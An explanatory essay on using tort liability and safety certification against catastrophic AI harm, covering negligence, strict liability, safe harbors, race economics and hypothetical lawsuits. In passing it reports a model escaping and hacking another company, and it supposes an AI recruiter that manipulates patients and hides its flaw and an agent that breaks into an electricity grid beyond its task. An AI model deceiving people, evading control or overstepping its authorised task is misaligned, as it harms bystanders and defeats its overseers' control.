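# Tort Liability and Certification as Measures against Catastrophic AI Risk

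## Tort liability, certification and catastrophic harm

Tort liability is the legal duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, and victims enforce it through private lawsuits. Certification is a finding by an outside body that a product or company meets a stated safety standard. Some lawyers and policy writers want to combine the two to govern artificial intelligence. Companies that build AI systems would pay for the harm those systems cause, but would face less liability if the systems passed an independent safety check. Supporters hope this would make developers more careful, especially about disasters that could kill many people.

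The proposals target "frontier" developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls the existing regulation of how these models are built and released "anemic" and expects tort law to be the main form of governance until that changes.

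### What a plaintiff must prove

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law. Judges built much of it case by case, although legislatures can change it by statute. Tort law can compensate victims, punish wrongdoers and deter people from causing harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). The case for using it against AI catastrophes is mainly about deterrence.

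The most general tort is negligence, which is liability only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that a company owes a general duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The duty covers physical injury and property damage, and much less often purely financial or emotional harm.
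- Breach: the defendant fell short of that duty, usually by acting carelessly.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened without the breach (actual cause), and the link between them is direct enough for the law to count it (proximate cause). Injuries that nobody could reasonably have anticipated usually fail the proximate-cause test.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises.

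Suppose a contractor is blasting rock for a new road, and a stone flies through the roof of a nearby house and injures the owner. To win in negligence, the owner must show that the contractor did something wrong, such as leaving off the heavy mats that hold debris down, and that this failure caused the injury. If the stone would have escaped even with the mats in place, the claim fails, however careless the contractor was.

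The best-known answer to how much care is reasonable comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944 the crew of a tug in New York Harbor readjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier. The lines gave way and six barges drifted off. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker's propeller, leaked and sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

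Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended. He put the question in terms of the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

B < P × L

or, in words, if the precaution costs less than the harm to be expected without it. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, and left it to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

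Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use under his name. The modern version goes step by step, comparing the cost of each extra precaution with the expected harm that it removes. Some figures that Ramakrishnan uses to illustrate a different point show how this works. A developer can choose among three safety programmes to guard against a disaster that would do $200 billion of damage:

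| Programme | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost of this step | Expected harm removed by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% (down from 2%) | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Each step reduces expected harm by more than it costs, so the formula requires the comprehensive programme. A developer that stopped at the advanced programme would be negligent, even though it had already cut the risk by three quarters.

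Real trials are much less tidy. Under California's standard instruction, jurors simply decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. AI disasters are harder still to judge because experts disagree deeply about P.

### Strict liability and defective products

Blasting is a textbook exception to negligence. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil uses blasting and a neighbour's pet tiger to explain strict liability, which is liability for harm however careful the defendant was. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that carry large risks even when done carefully. The owner of a house damaged by blasting therefore has to prove only that the blasting caused the damage, not that the blaster was careless.

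The choice of liability rule affects how often people do dangerous things, as well as who wins in court. Under negligence, a contractor that always blasts carefully pays nothing for accidents, no matter how often it blasts. Under strict liability, each extra blast raises the damages it can expect to pay, so it has a reason to blast less often or use a drill instead. Economists distinguish between the level of care (how safely someone does something) and the level of activity (how much of it they do).

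Weil thinks that negligence cases seldom address whether an AI developer should have released a risky model at all, just as a court asks whether a driver was speeding or texting but not whether he needed such a large car. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

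Product liability is a separate body of law for defective goods. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. In principle, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. If the stone flew because a faulty detonator fired early, the homeowner could sue the detonator's manufacturer.

How strict product liability is depends on the kind of defect. A manufacturing defect, as The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains, is a departure from the product's own design, such as one bad detonator in a good batch. A design defect affects every unit, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. For design and warning defects, courts often weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, which Ramakrishnan considers quite close to a negligence test. This distinction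 matters for AI because a flaw in a model will usually be present in every copy. It is still unsettled whether an AI model counts as a "product".

### Who pays, and how much

More than one party is often responsible for a harm. One company might train an AI model, a second might adapt it for a particular job, and a third might sell it to the public. Most states use joint and several liability in such cases, Weil explains in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one of the responsible parties, but can't collect more than that award in total. Whoever pays can then sue the others for their shares, which is called a contribution claim.

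Suppose the homeowner's losses come to $300,000, and the jury puts 70% of the responsibility on the contractor and 30% on the detonator's manufacturer. Under joint and several liability, the homeowner can collect all $300,000 from the manufacturer, which then has to recover $210,000 from the contractor. If the contractor is bankrupt, the manufacturer bears that loss. In states that use several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the homeowner would get $90,000 from the manufacturer and bear the other $210,000.

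The $300,000 is compensatory damages, money meant to put the victim back where they were before the injury. Compensatory damages can cover pain and suffering as well as repairs and medical bills. Punitive damages are awarded on top of this to punish or deter, and only for especially bad behaviour, such as setting off the charge knowing that the family was at home and in range. Under current law a plaintiff generally has to show malice or recklessness to get them, and the US Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the compensatory award.

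### Standards, audits, certificates and licences

These four words are easy to run together, but they refer to different things.

A standard is a rule that states what a safe system or a careful developer must do. AI has few settled standards. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, quoted by Weil, Anthropic described AI safety as a field where "best practices are the subject of original scientific research".

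In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to pass a law requiring large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The value of an audit depends on the rule it checks against. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed a safety plan the company wrote itself, a weak plan can pass.

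Certification adds a formal verdict that the standard has been met, on which customers, insurers or courts can rely. US bills call the certifier, the body that gives this verdict, a "multistakeholder regulatory organization" (MRO) or an "independent verification organization" (IVO). Certification is voluntary in the schemes discussed here. A developer can release its model without it, but gets no legal protection.

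A licence is permission that a company must have before it acts. For example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Weil mentions similar approval as a possible backstop for AI, in case liability cannot address the most extreme risks.

### What a certificate can do in court

A safe harbor is a rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet set conditions. Certification could be one of those conditions, and the protection it provides could range from none to a complete defence.

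At the bottom of the scale, the certificate has no legal effect, though it may impress customers or lower an insurance premium.

At the next level up, a certificate is evidence of care, which the jury can weigh with the other evidence. Developers already cite their own tests in this way. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged role in his death, the company answered that the model had passed "thorough testing", Ramakrishnan reports. A certificate would let a developer cite an outside certifier's judgment instead of its own.

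A stronger form is the rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that a certified developer took due care unless the plaintiff rebuts this with evidence. The plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption may add little unless the statute also demands stronger proof than usual. It could matter more where courts would otherwise let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow that inference when a model clearly malfunctions, and a presumption in the developer's favour would work against that.

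The strongest form of protection is an affirmative defense, a fact that defeats the claim if the defendant proves it. The developer would have to prove that its system was certified and that it met any other conditions in the statute, such as having been honest with the certifier. It could then win even if the plaintiff had good evidence of carelessness. California's SB 813 is one attempt to write protection for certified developers into law.

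The value of each form also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, evidence or a presumption of care is of little use to a defendant, who is liable even if it took care. To help, a certificate would have to be a full defence or move the developer to a more lenient rule. In 2016 the legal scholar Matthew Scherer proposed something like the second option, in which strict liability would normally apply to AI that a dedicated agency had not certified as safe.

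### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of mass death or many billions of dollars, up to human extinction. The most useful source for a lower boundary is California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. It sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA).

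Other states use much the same threshold. New York's original law referred to 100 or more people, but the state has since adopted California's figures (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois's definition is "virtually identical" to both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

There are three main routes to harm on this scale:

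- Misuse: someone uses a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to mount a cyberattack, that they could not have managed without it.
- Loss of control: a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it. In one incident that Ramakrishnan describes, a model in use inside a frontier company escaped and hacked into another company.
- Infrastructure failure: a model that helps run a power grid, a hospital network or a payment system breaks down, and the service goes down with it.

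California's definition does not cover all of this. It includes help with weapons, escape from control, and cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It would probably exclude a cyberattack closely directed by a human hacker. It would probably also exclude a mistake by a model running a power grid, even if the resulting blackout killed hundreds of people. Tort law has no such list, so a victim can sue over any of these events if the elements of a claim are met.

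The threshold is also low compared with the harms that worry many researchers. US regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, so 50 deaths come to about $500 million, which the largest developers could pay. A million deaths come to $10 trillion, which would leave any developer judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Nobody could bring a claim at all if the disaster stopped the courts from working or caused human extinction. In his interview with Filan, Weil calls all three kinds of harm "practically non-compensable".

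This is why so much of the debate concerns near misses, or "warning shots" as some writers call them, which are smaller incidents that a court can compensate and that have the same cause as a possible catastrophe. Weil imagines an AI system recruiting patients for a risky drug trial. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. A court can handle their injuries in the ordinary way, but the system has also shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system with the same flaw might hide it until it could do far more damage. Weil would have the court add punitive damages to reflect that larger risk, even if the developer had not been malicious or reckless, which would change current law considerably.

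## The argument for linking liability to certification

Punitive damages for near misses would rely on courts alone. An older proposal, from Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), would add a certifying agency. A national statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would create the agency to certify AI systems as safe, but the agency could not ban them. A company could sell an uncertified system, but it would face much harsher liability if the system hurt someone.

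### How Scherer's scheme would work

The legislature would first set the goals of making AI safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. The executive branch would then appoint an independent board, with the legislature's approval, to write the detailed rules. The board would also have to define "artificial intelligence", which Scherer found so difficult that he left it to the agency. The legislature would have to ratify the definition, which would determine the scope of the agency's powers.

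A developer that wanted a certificate would first test its system under the agency's rules. The rules would confine tests to a closed environment, for example by barring connections to other computers, robots or 3-D printers. Developers that followed them would not be strictly liable for harm during testing.

The developer would then apply by submitting its complete source code, test results and a description of the hardware and software it had used. Agency staff would run their own tests and compare the system with published standards, which might cover the risk of physical injury, the system's goals and the means of keeping it under human control. They could certify a system for only some uses.

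The certificate would change what a victim had to prove. Anyone harmed by a certified system would have to show negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If the system had no certificate, every company that developed, distributed, sold or operated it would be strictly liable, and the victim could collect the full damages from any one of them. Scherer hoped that this would make distributors examine an uncertified system carefully before they sold it. If someone had modified a certified system, the court would decide when it stopped matching the certified version, and only companies involved after that point would lose their protection from strict liability.

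Negligence is already the rule for most accidents in the United States. A certified developer would therefore face roughly the same rule as most defendants do today, and its main reward would be avoiding a stricter rule that the same statute created.

Scherer also proposed a fund for victims whose defendants could not pay. If every company behind a certified system was insolvent, a victim who had won in court could claim the unpaid damages from the fund, which the agency would run and finance with either its fees or public money. The fund would not cover uncertified systems. It would help victims, but it would make developers more careful only if the riskier ones paid higher fees, which Scherer did not propose.

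He had two reasons for wanting an agency to judge safety. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose cases by how much they are likely to win, so the cases that reach court may not involve the most dangerous systems. Juries also learn little about a technology's overall risks and benefits, because they hear about a single accident, often from experts whom each side has picked for their opinions. He kept tort law as the means of enforcement because he feared that an agency with the power to ban products would stifle innovation.

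He worried that AI systems would behave in ways their designers could not foresee, which might leave victims with nobody to sue. He also worried about loss of control, and distinguished between a system that its own operators can no longer control and one that no human can control. He discussed warnings that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, but did not say whether he believed them.

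But he doubted that his scheme would be enough for catastrophic risks. Early in the article he writes that legal remedies available only after the harm might be ineffective against such a risk. Near the end he says that if AI does pose one, a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, which prohibits sales before approval, "might be necessary".

### The seven premises

To defend a scheme like this as protection against catastrophe, one has to accept seven premises:

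1. Developers bear only part of the harm they risk, so they take too little care.
2. Courts would make them pay.
3. Firms that expect to pay take more care.
4. The incentive survives when the harm exceeds what a firm can pay.
5. Certifiers can measure the care that matters for catastrophe and will report it truthfully.
6. The legal reward draws firms in without removing more care than the certificate adds.
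7. The scheme beats the available alternatives.

The argument for liability alone requires premises 1 to 4, and some form of premise 7 if liability is to be the main policy. Weil (2024) defends roughly that position in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. The version he presented in February 2026 has no certifier. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), it consists of strict liability, compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

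Weil told Filan that the main advantage of liability is that nobody in government has to know which precautions work. Developers have most of the expertise, and having to pay for any harm gives them a reason to find out which ones work. A developer that was unsure about a new model might wait six months for better tools to inspect it, even though no rule required it to.

Certification lacks that advantage, so only certification needs premises 5 and 6. A certifier has to know what makes a system dangerous before anything has gone wrong, and it has to be honest about developers that may be paying its fees. The reward also has to be large enough that developers apply, but if it is too large, a certified developer may have little left to fear from being careless.

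The argument still needs premises 2 to 4 when a certifier is added. A developer that never expects to lose a lawsuit gains nothing from protection against one. If a developer could cause a disaster whose damages far exceed its assets, it can lose only those assets, so the protection can't be worth more than that. An inspector might still find a dangerous fault that the threat of a lawsuit would not have prevented, but under a voluntary scheme the inspection happens only if the developer wants it.

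### The economics of care

Economists have a simple model of why liability should make people careful, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out. Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The probability falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The total expected cost to society is

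x + p(x)h

and the best level of care, *x\**, is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. At that level, one more dollar of care would prevent just one dollar of expected harm.

A company that never pays for accidents bears only the first part of the sum, *x*, so it spends nothing. Under strict liability the company pays *h* whenever there is an accident, so its expected cost is x + p(x)h. This is the same as society's cost, so the company minimises it by choosing *x\**.

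Negligence leads to the same level of care for a different reason. Suppose that courts require companies to spend *x\**. A company that does so owes no damages, so its total cost is *x\**. A company that spends less is liable for any accident, so it expects to pay x + p(x)h, which is at least x\* + p(x\*)h and therefore more than *x\**. Spending more than *x\** brings no legal benefit, so the cheapest choice is to meet the standard exactly.

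Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. Its developer can take either or both of two precautions. Precaution A costs $150 million a year and cuts that chance by 0.5 percentage points. Precaution B costs $60 million a year and cuts it by 0.4 points.

| Precautions taken | Yearly cost of care | Remaining yearly risk | Expected harm per year | Total expected cost |
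|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $500 million | $500 million |
| A only | $150 million | 0.5% | $250 million | $400 million |
| B only | $60 million | 0.6% | $300 million | $360 million |
| A and B | $210 million | 0.1% | $50 million | $260 million |

A developer that pays for all the harm takes both precautions, because doing so gives it the lowest total expected cost, $260 million. A 0.1% risk remains each year, or about a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster over ten years. Full liability gives the developer a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but it does not eliminate the risk and isn't meant to.

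If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, it would take neither precaution. Precaution B would still cost $60 million but would save the developer only $20 million in expected damages. Precaution A would cost $150 million and save it $25 million. The developer would be taking too little care, in the sense used in premise 1, because it would turn down precautions that are well worth their cost to everyone together.

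Strict liability and negligence both lead the developer to take precautions A and B in this example, but negligence requires the court to know much more. Under strict liability, the court only has to know that the system caused $50 billion of harm. Under negligence, it also has to know that A and B were available, what they cost, how much they would have reduced the risk, and whether the developer took them. Courts can't see some precautions, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. If B were also hard to see, such as how closely engineers read their test results, a developer could skip it and still appear careful under negligence, but would have to pay for the resulting accidents under strict liability.

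The choice of rule also affects whether the developer runs the system at all. Suppose the system earns $230 million a year before the cost of precautions. Under negligence, a developer that takes both precautions spends $210 million, owes nothing for accidents and makes $20 million. But the victims bear another $50 million of expected harm, so the system costs society $30 million a year more than it brings in. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that $50 million too, so it would lose $30 million a year by releasing the system and would not release it. The careful blasting contractor had the same reason to blast too often, and Shavell shows that the problem is general.

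These results assume that the company pays whenever it is liable, that it responds sensibly to expected costs, and that it has the $50 billion. The model therefore assumes premises 2, 3 and 4. It does show that care will be too low if premise 1 is true and nothing else corrects the problem.

### Whether developers bear too little of the harm

The usual argument for premise 1 is that the price of access to a model reflects its value to the buyer and its cost to the seller, but not the risk to anyone else. If terrorists use the model to build a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. Economists call such a cost a negative externality, and their standard remedy is to make whoever creates it pay.

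Weil points out that a tax suits carbon emissions because every tonne does about the same damage and the harm from any particular tonne can't be traced. He thinks AI is closer to the reverse. Nobody knows how much risk a given training run adds, but when an AI system hurts people, it will often be possible to identify the system and the company behind it.

One objection is that customers already pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to other businesses. An unsafe model costs those businesses money, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider can recover some of what it spends on safety through higher fees. Competition among the businesses generally increases the provider's investment in safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also notes that a developer could lose its users' trust after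 a risky release.

These incentives are probably strongest for failures that customers notice. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't give its clients false information about their accounts. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, since the bank would be no worse off than anyone else if the stranger succeeded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source.

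Premise 1 has little direct evidence and rests mostly on theory, although the theory is very standard. The 2025 edition of that report acknowledged a lack of studies on safety investment in the AI market. It relied instead on economic theory and on research into other industries with high fixed costs, low costs per extra customer and strong network effects, where highly competitive firms tend to invest too little in safety. The 2026 edition notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

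A second objection is that developers don't capture all the benefits of AI either. A model that helps cure a disease benefits far more people than its developer can charge. If developers had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit, they might build too little.

Weil replies that governments can reward those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, and that excusing developers from liability for the harm they cause is a badly targeted subsidy. He also expects liability to work mostly by encouraging precautions that leave the benefits intact. In the running example, this is clearly true of A and B, which make the system safer without making it less useful. The objection is stronger when the only way to reduce the risk is not to release the system. A system that would lose $30 million a year under strict liability might still be worth releasing if it did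 $100 million of good that its developer couldn't charge for. Weil's answer then depends on the government paying the subsidy.

### Developers would die too

Perhaps the most natural objection is that if AI companies' systems might kill everybody, the people who run those companies already have the strongest possible reason to be careful, because they would die too.

Fear of their own deaths gives an AI developer's staff a strong reason to be careful only when a disaster would kill nearly everyone. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage, or a disease that killed 100,000 people, would also be a catastrophe, but the staff would almost certainly survive it.

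Even then, they bear only a tiny part of the harm. In his interview with Filan, Weil accepts that destroying the world would be bad for the people who did it, but says they would not feel it as much as the deaths of eight billion people. If a company with 5,000 employees runs a 1% risk of human extinction, and each life is valued at the $10 million that US regulators use, the employees' own lives account for $500 million of expected harm. Everyone's lives together account for $800 trillion, more than a million times as much, before counting any future generations. Most employees also care about their families and friends, but counting those lives too would still leave out almost all of the harm.

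Some people might also accept the risk for selfish reasons. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" and concludes that, from the point of view of people already alive, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If that's right, an executive who cares mainly about living longer could take a gamble that looks terrible to someone who also cares about future generations. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should.

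Others may think that their own choices hardly matter. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, imagines an OpenAI researcher who expects AI to kill everyone. The researcher reasons that OpenAI would carry on without them, and that Google would carry on if OpenAI closed, so they might as well take the salary.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this reasoning as a race between two players. Suppose that being first to release an advanced system costs $20 billion and wins a $300 billion prize if the system is safe, which has a 90% chance. If it isn't safe, both players suffer a catastrophe that each counts as a $5 trillion loss. The first to release can expect to lose $250 billion, so neither player would release if it were alone. But a player that holds back while its rival releases faces the same 10% chance of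 catastrophe and can't win the prize, so it can expect to lose $500 billion. Each player is therefore $250 billion better off going first than letting its rival do so. A worse catastrophe wouldn't reduce this incentive, because it would add the same expected loss whether a player went first or held back.

The result is worse if a player believes it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of a safe release at 90% and its rival's at 85%, the advantage of going first doubles to $500 billion, and a bigger potential catastrophe now makes it *more* eager to race. Tan sees this thinking in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

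The model depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will release at the same moment whatever the first player does. If holding back gave everyone more time for safety research, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan also had in mind a contest between countries in which the loser gets almost nothing, which is more extreme than the present competition between AI companies. Still, the model shows why even a severe disaster may not deter competitors if it would hit everyone.

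A loss that falls only on the player that releases an unsafe system does change the comparison. Tan suggests that developers deposit money before release and forfeit it if they release without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the first version of the example above, the deposit would have to exceed $250 billion to make an uncertified release unattractive. Tan accepts that a developer might still forfeit this much if coming second meant losing everything, and would combine the deposit with an agreement to share the winner's profits.

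An experiment gives some reason to doubt that people in a race respond to personal risk at all. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more and moved the player forward faster, but raised that player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players' choices followed their position in the race rather than the level of risk. A game with modest stakes is weak evidence about how a board of directors would behave. But if the result carries over to companies, it is also a problem for premise 3, because liability is another risk that falls on the person choosing.

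### How much of the problem is competition

Developers might take too little care because they bear only part of the harm and because they fear losing to their rivals. Tort law directly remedies the first problem but not the second, so it matters how much each contributes.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out what all three have at stake, so the model includes the companies' interest in their own survival. They still finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to serve their joint interests would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

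Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. The rest comes from each company counting only its own share of the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, competition explains 44%. Gan took the speed and the 75% risk from an illustrative scenario and adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies raced at that speed, so his figures can't show that real companies are racing this fast. They also leave out losses to everyone except the companies, which are tort law's main concern, so the share due to harm that companies don't pay for could well be larger.

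Voluntary agreements have so far not addressed the speed of AI development. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race, since each company would still gain as much from moving faster.

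Liability for the full harm would make moving fast more expensive for every company that the courts can reach, but lawsuits can't address some of the damage that racing causes. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up. OpenAI responds by moving faster and taking less care, and then releases a system that hurts people. The victims could sue OpenAI, but Meta's connection to the harm would be far too remote for a court to hold Meta liable.

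## Whether courts would hold AI developers liable

Premise 2 is that courts would make developers pay for the harm they cause. People can sue AI companies for negligence without any new statute. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, finds that developers who take too little care face substantial liability. It also finds that how courts would treat someone else's misuse of a model is very uncertain, and that states are likely to differ.

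The premise is most plausible when the developer's own carelessness is easy to identify, such as poor security. It is least plausible when a criminal uses a model that anyone can download. Three invented cases show where a claim might fail:

- The weapon: A man with little training in biology uses a model to help him make a pathogen. He releases it and thousands of people die.
- The rogue agent: A business asks an AI agent to cut its computing costs. The agent breaks into an electricity company's systems, which nobody told it to do, and causes a blackout that kills hundreds of people.
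- The theft: An employee copies a developer's unreleased model and sells it to a gang. The gang uses it to shut down hospitals, and patients die.

### Whether the developer owes a duty

The general duty of care in negligence seems to cover the developers in all three cases. But courts make exceptions, especially when the harm comes through someone else's wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to check that their customers hold valid driving licences, even though some will predictably drive badly.

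The developer in the weapon case would ask for a similar exception, and the number of victims might help its argument. In 2023 the California Supreme Court decided that employers owe no duty to the families of workers who catch COVID-19 on the job and bring it home. Ramakrishnan cites that case for the principle that courts can refuse to recognise a duty if the consequences for the community would be intolerable. A judge might find it intolerable to allow claims from everyone infected with an engineered disease.

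Victims seem to have a stronger claim when the harm follows a theft. After a Florida man died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, his widow sued the US government, claiming the anthrax came from one of its laboratories. The Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that a laboratory holding such material has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A developer that knows its model could help someone kill is in a similar position.

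In the rogue agent case, no human criminal intervenes between the developer's actions and the blackout. A California law, AB 316, also stops companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves simply by saying that it acted autonomously, as Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI*. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

### Proving carelessness

To prove breach, a plaintiff has to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay critical of using liability to govern AI, points out that software makers have long been hard to sue and that AI has no clear standard of care.

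Industry custom, meaning what other companies do, is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the matter. The classic authority is another of Judge Hand's tugboat cases, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs each lost a barge in a storm off New Jersey because neither had a working radio to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies the same principle to frontier AI, where courts would ask what was reasonable rather than merely what was common. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), technical standards and statutes can also be evidence of what reasonable care requires.

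In practice, custom will probably still matter a lot. If every other developer blocks questions about making pathogens, the developer in the weapon case will struggle to explain why it did not. RAND warns that developers who don't use the industry's leading safety practices could greatly increase their exposure to liability. But if no developer takes a particular precaution, the plaintiffs need an expert who can persuade a jury that the whole industry should have taken it. The victims of the theft have an easier task because companies have been protecting valuable secrets from their own employees for decades, and jurors can compare the developer's security with theirs.

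The rogue agent raises a different difficulty, because nobody may be able to explain why it attacked the electricity company. Ramakrishnan thinks people exaggerate this problem. In negligence cases about cars, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the model and overall fatality rates. When a company's employee hurts someone, courts ask how well the company trained and supervised that employee, and nobody has to explain how the employee's brain works. A court could likewise ask how the developer tested the agent, what the developer found and who decided to release it.

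Some fault will still be impossible to prove. If the developer ran every known test and the agent passed them all, the blackout's victims would have to argue that it was careless to release an agent with so much power when nobody could rule out behaviour like this. Letting the jury infer carelessness from the malfunction, as Ramakrishnan proposes, would help the victims get to trial, but the developer could still win.

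### Proving causation

The families in the weapon case would have to show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. In a civil trial, they normally have to show that this is more likely than not. Suppose 10 in every 100 plots like this would succeed without the model and 15 would succeed with it. Five of those 15 successes, or a third, are due to the model, so any particular attack would probably have succeeded anyway. The developer should therefore win on those figures alone, even though its model made successful attacks 50% more common. For the families to win on statistics alone, the model would have to more than double the success rate.

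Evidence about the attacker could change the result. If he used the model through the developer's website, the logs might show that he was stuck until it helped him. If he downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and ran them on his own computer, there might be no record of which model he used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to release the weights, which is riskier, although a jury might hold that choice against them.

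The families must also show that the developer's particular mistake caused the harm. If the developer skipped a test, they have to show that the test would have led it to add a safeguard or delay the release. Weil thinks this requirement will make many AI claims difficult, because nobody can trace how skipping a test affected a model's behaviour.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In one case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor last seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing. Nobody could know whether a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages. In another, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury can conclude that the negligence caused it. This reasoning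 would help the families if the developer had ignored warnings about pathogens. It is hard to know whether judges would be as generous with billions of dollars at stake.

Someone else's deliberate crime can also break the chain of proximate cause. But the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, makes an exception when the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. The exception covers a developer that left its model open to thieves. It would probably also cover the weapon case, because frontier developers have publicly promised to guard against severe misuse, so they could hardly call it unforeseeable.

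In the rogue agent case, liability depends largely on how specifically the harm must be foreseeable. The developer could have predicted that agents sometimes break rules to reach a goal, but nobody could have predicted that this agent would attack this electricity company in this way. Yao accepts that courts might treat the more general prediction as enough. They would still have to divide responsibility between the developer and the business that used the agent, and Yao wants them to use records of the interaction to find when the agent departed from what the business had authorised.

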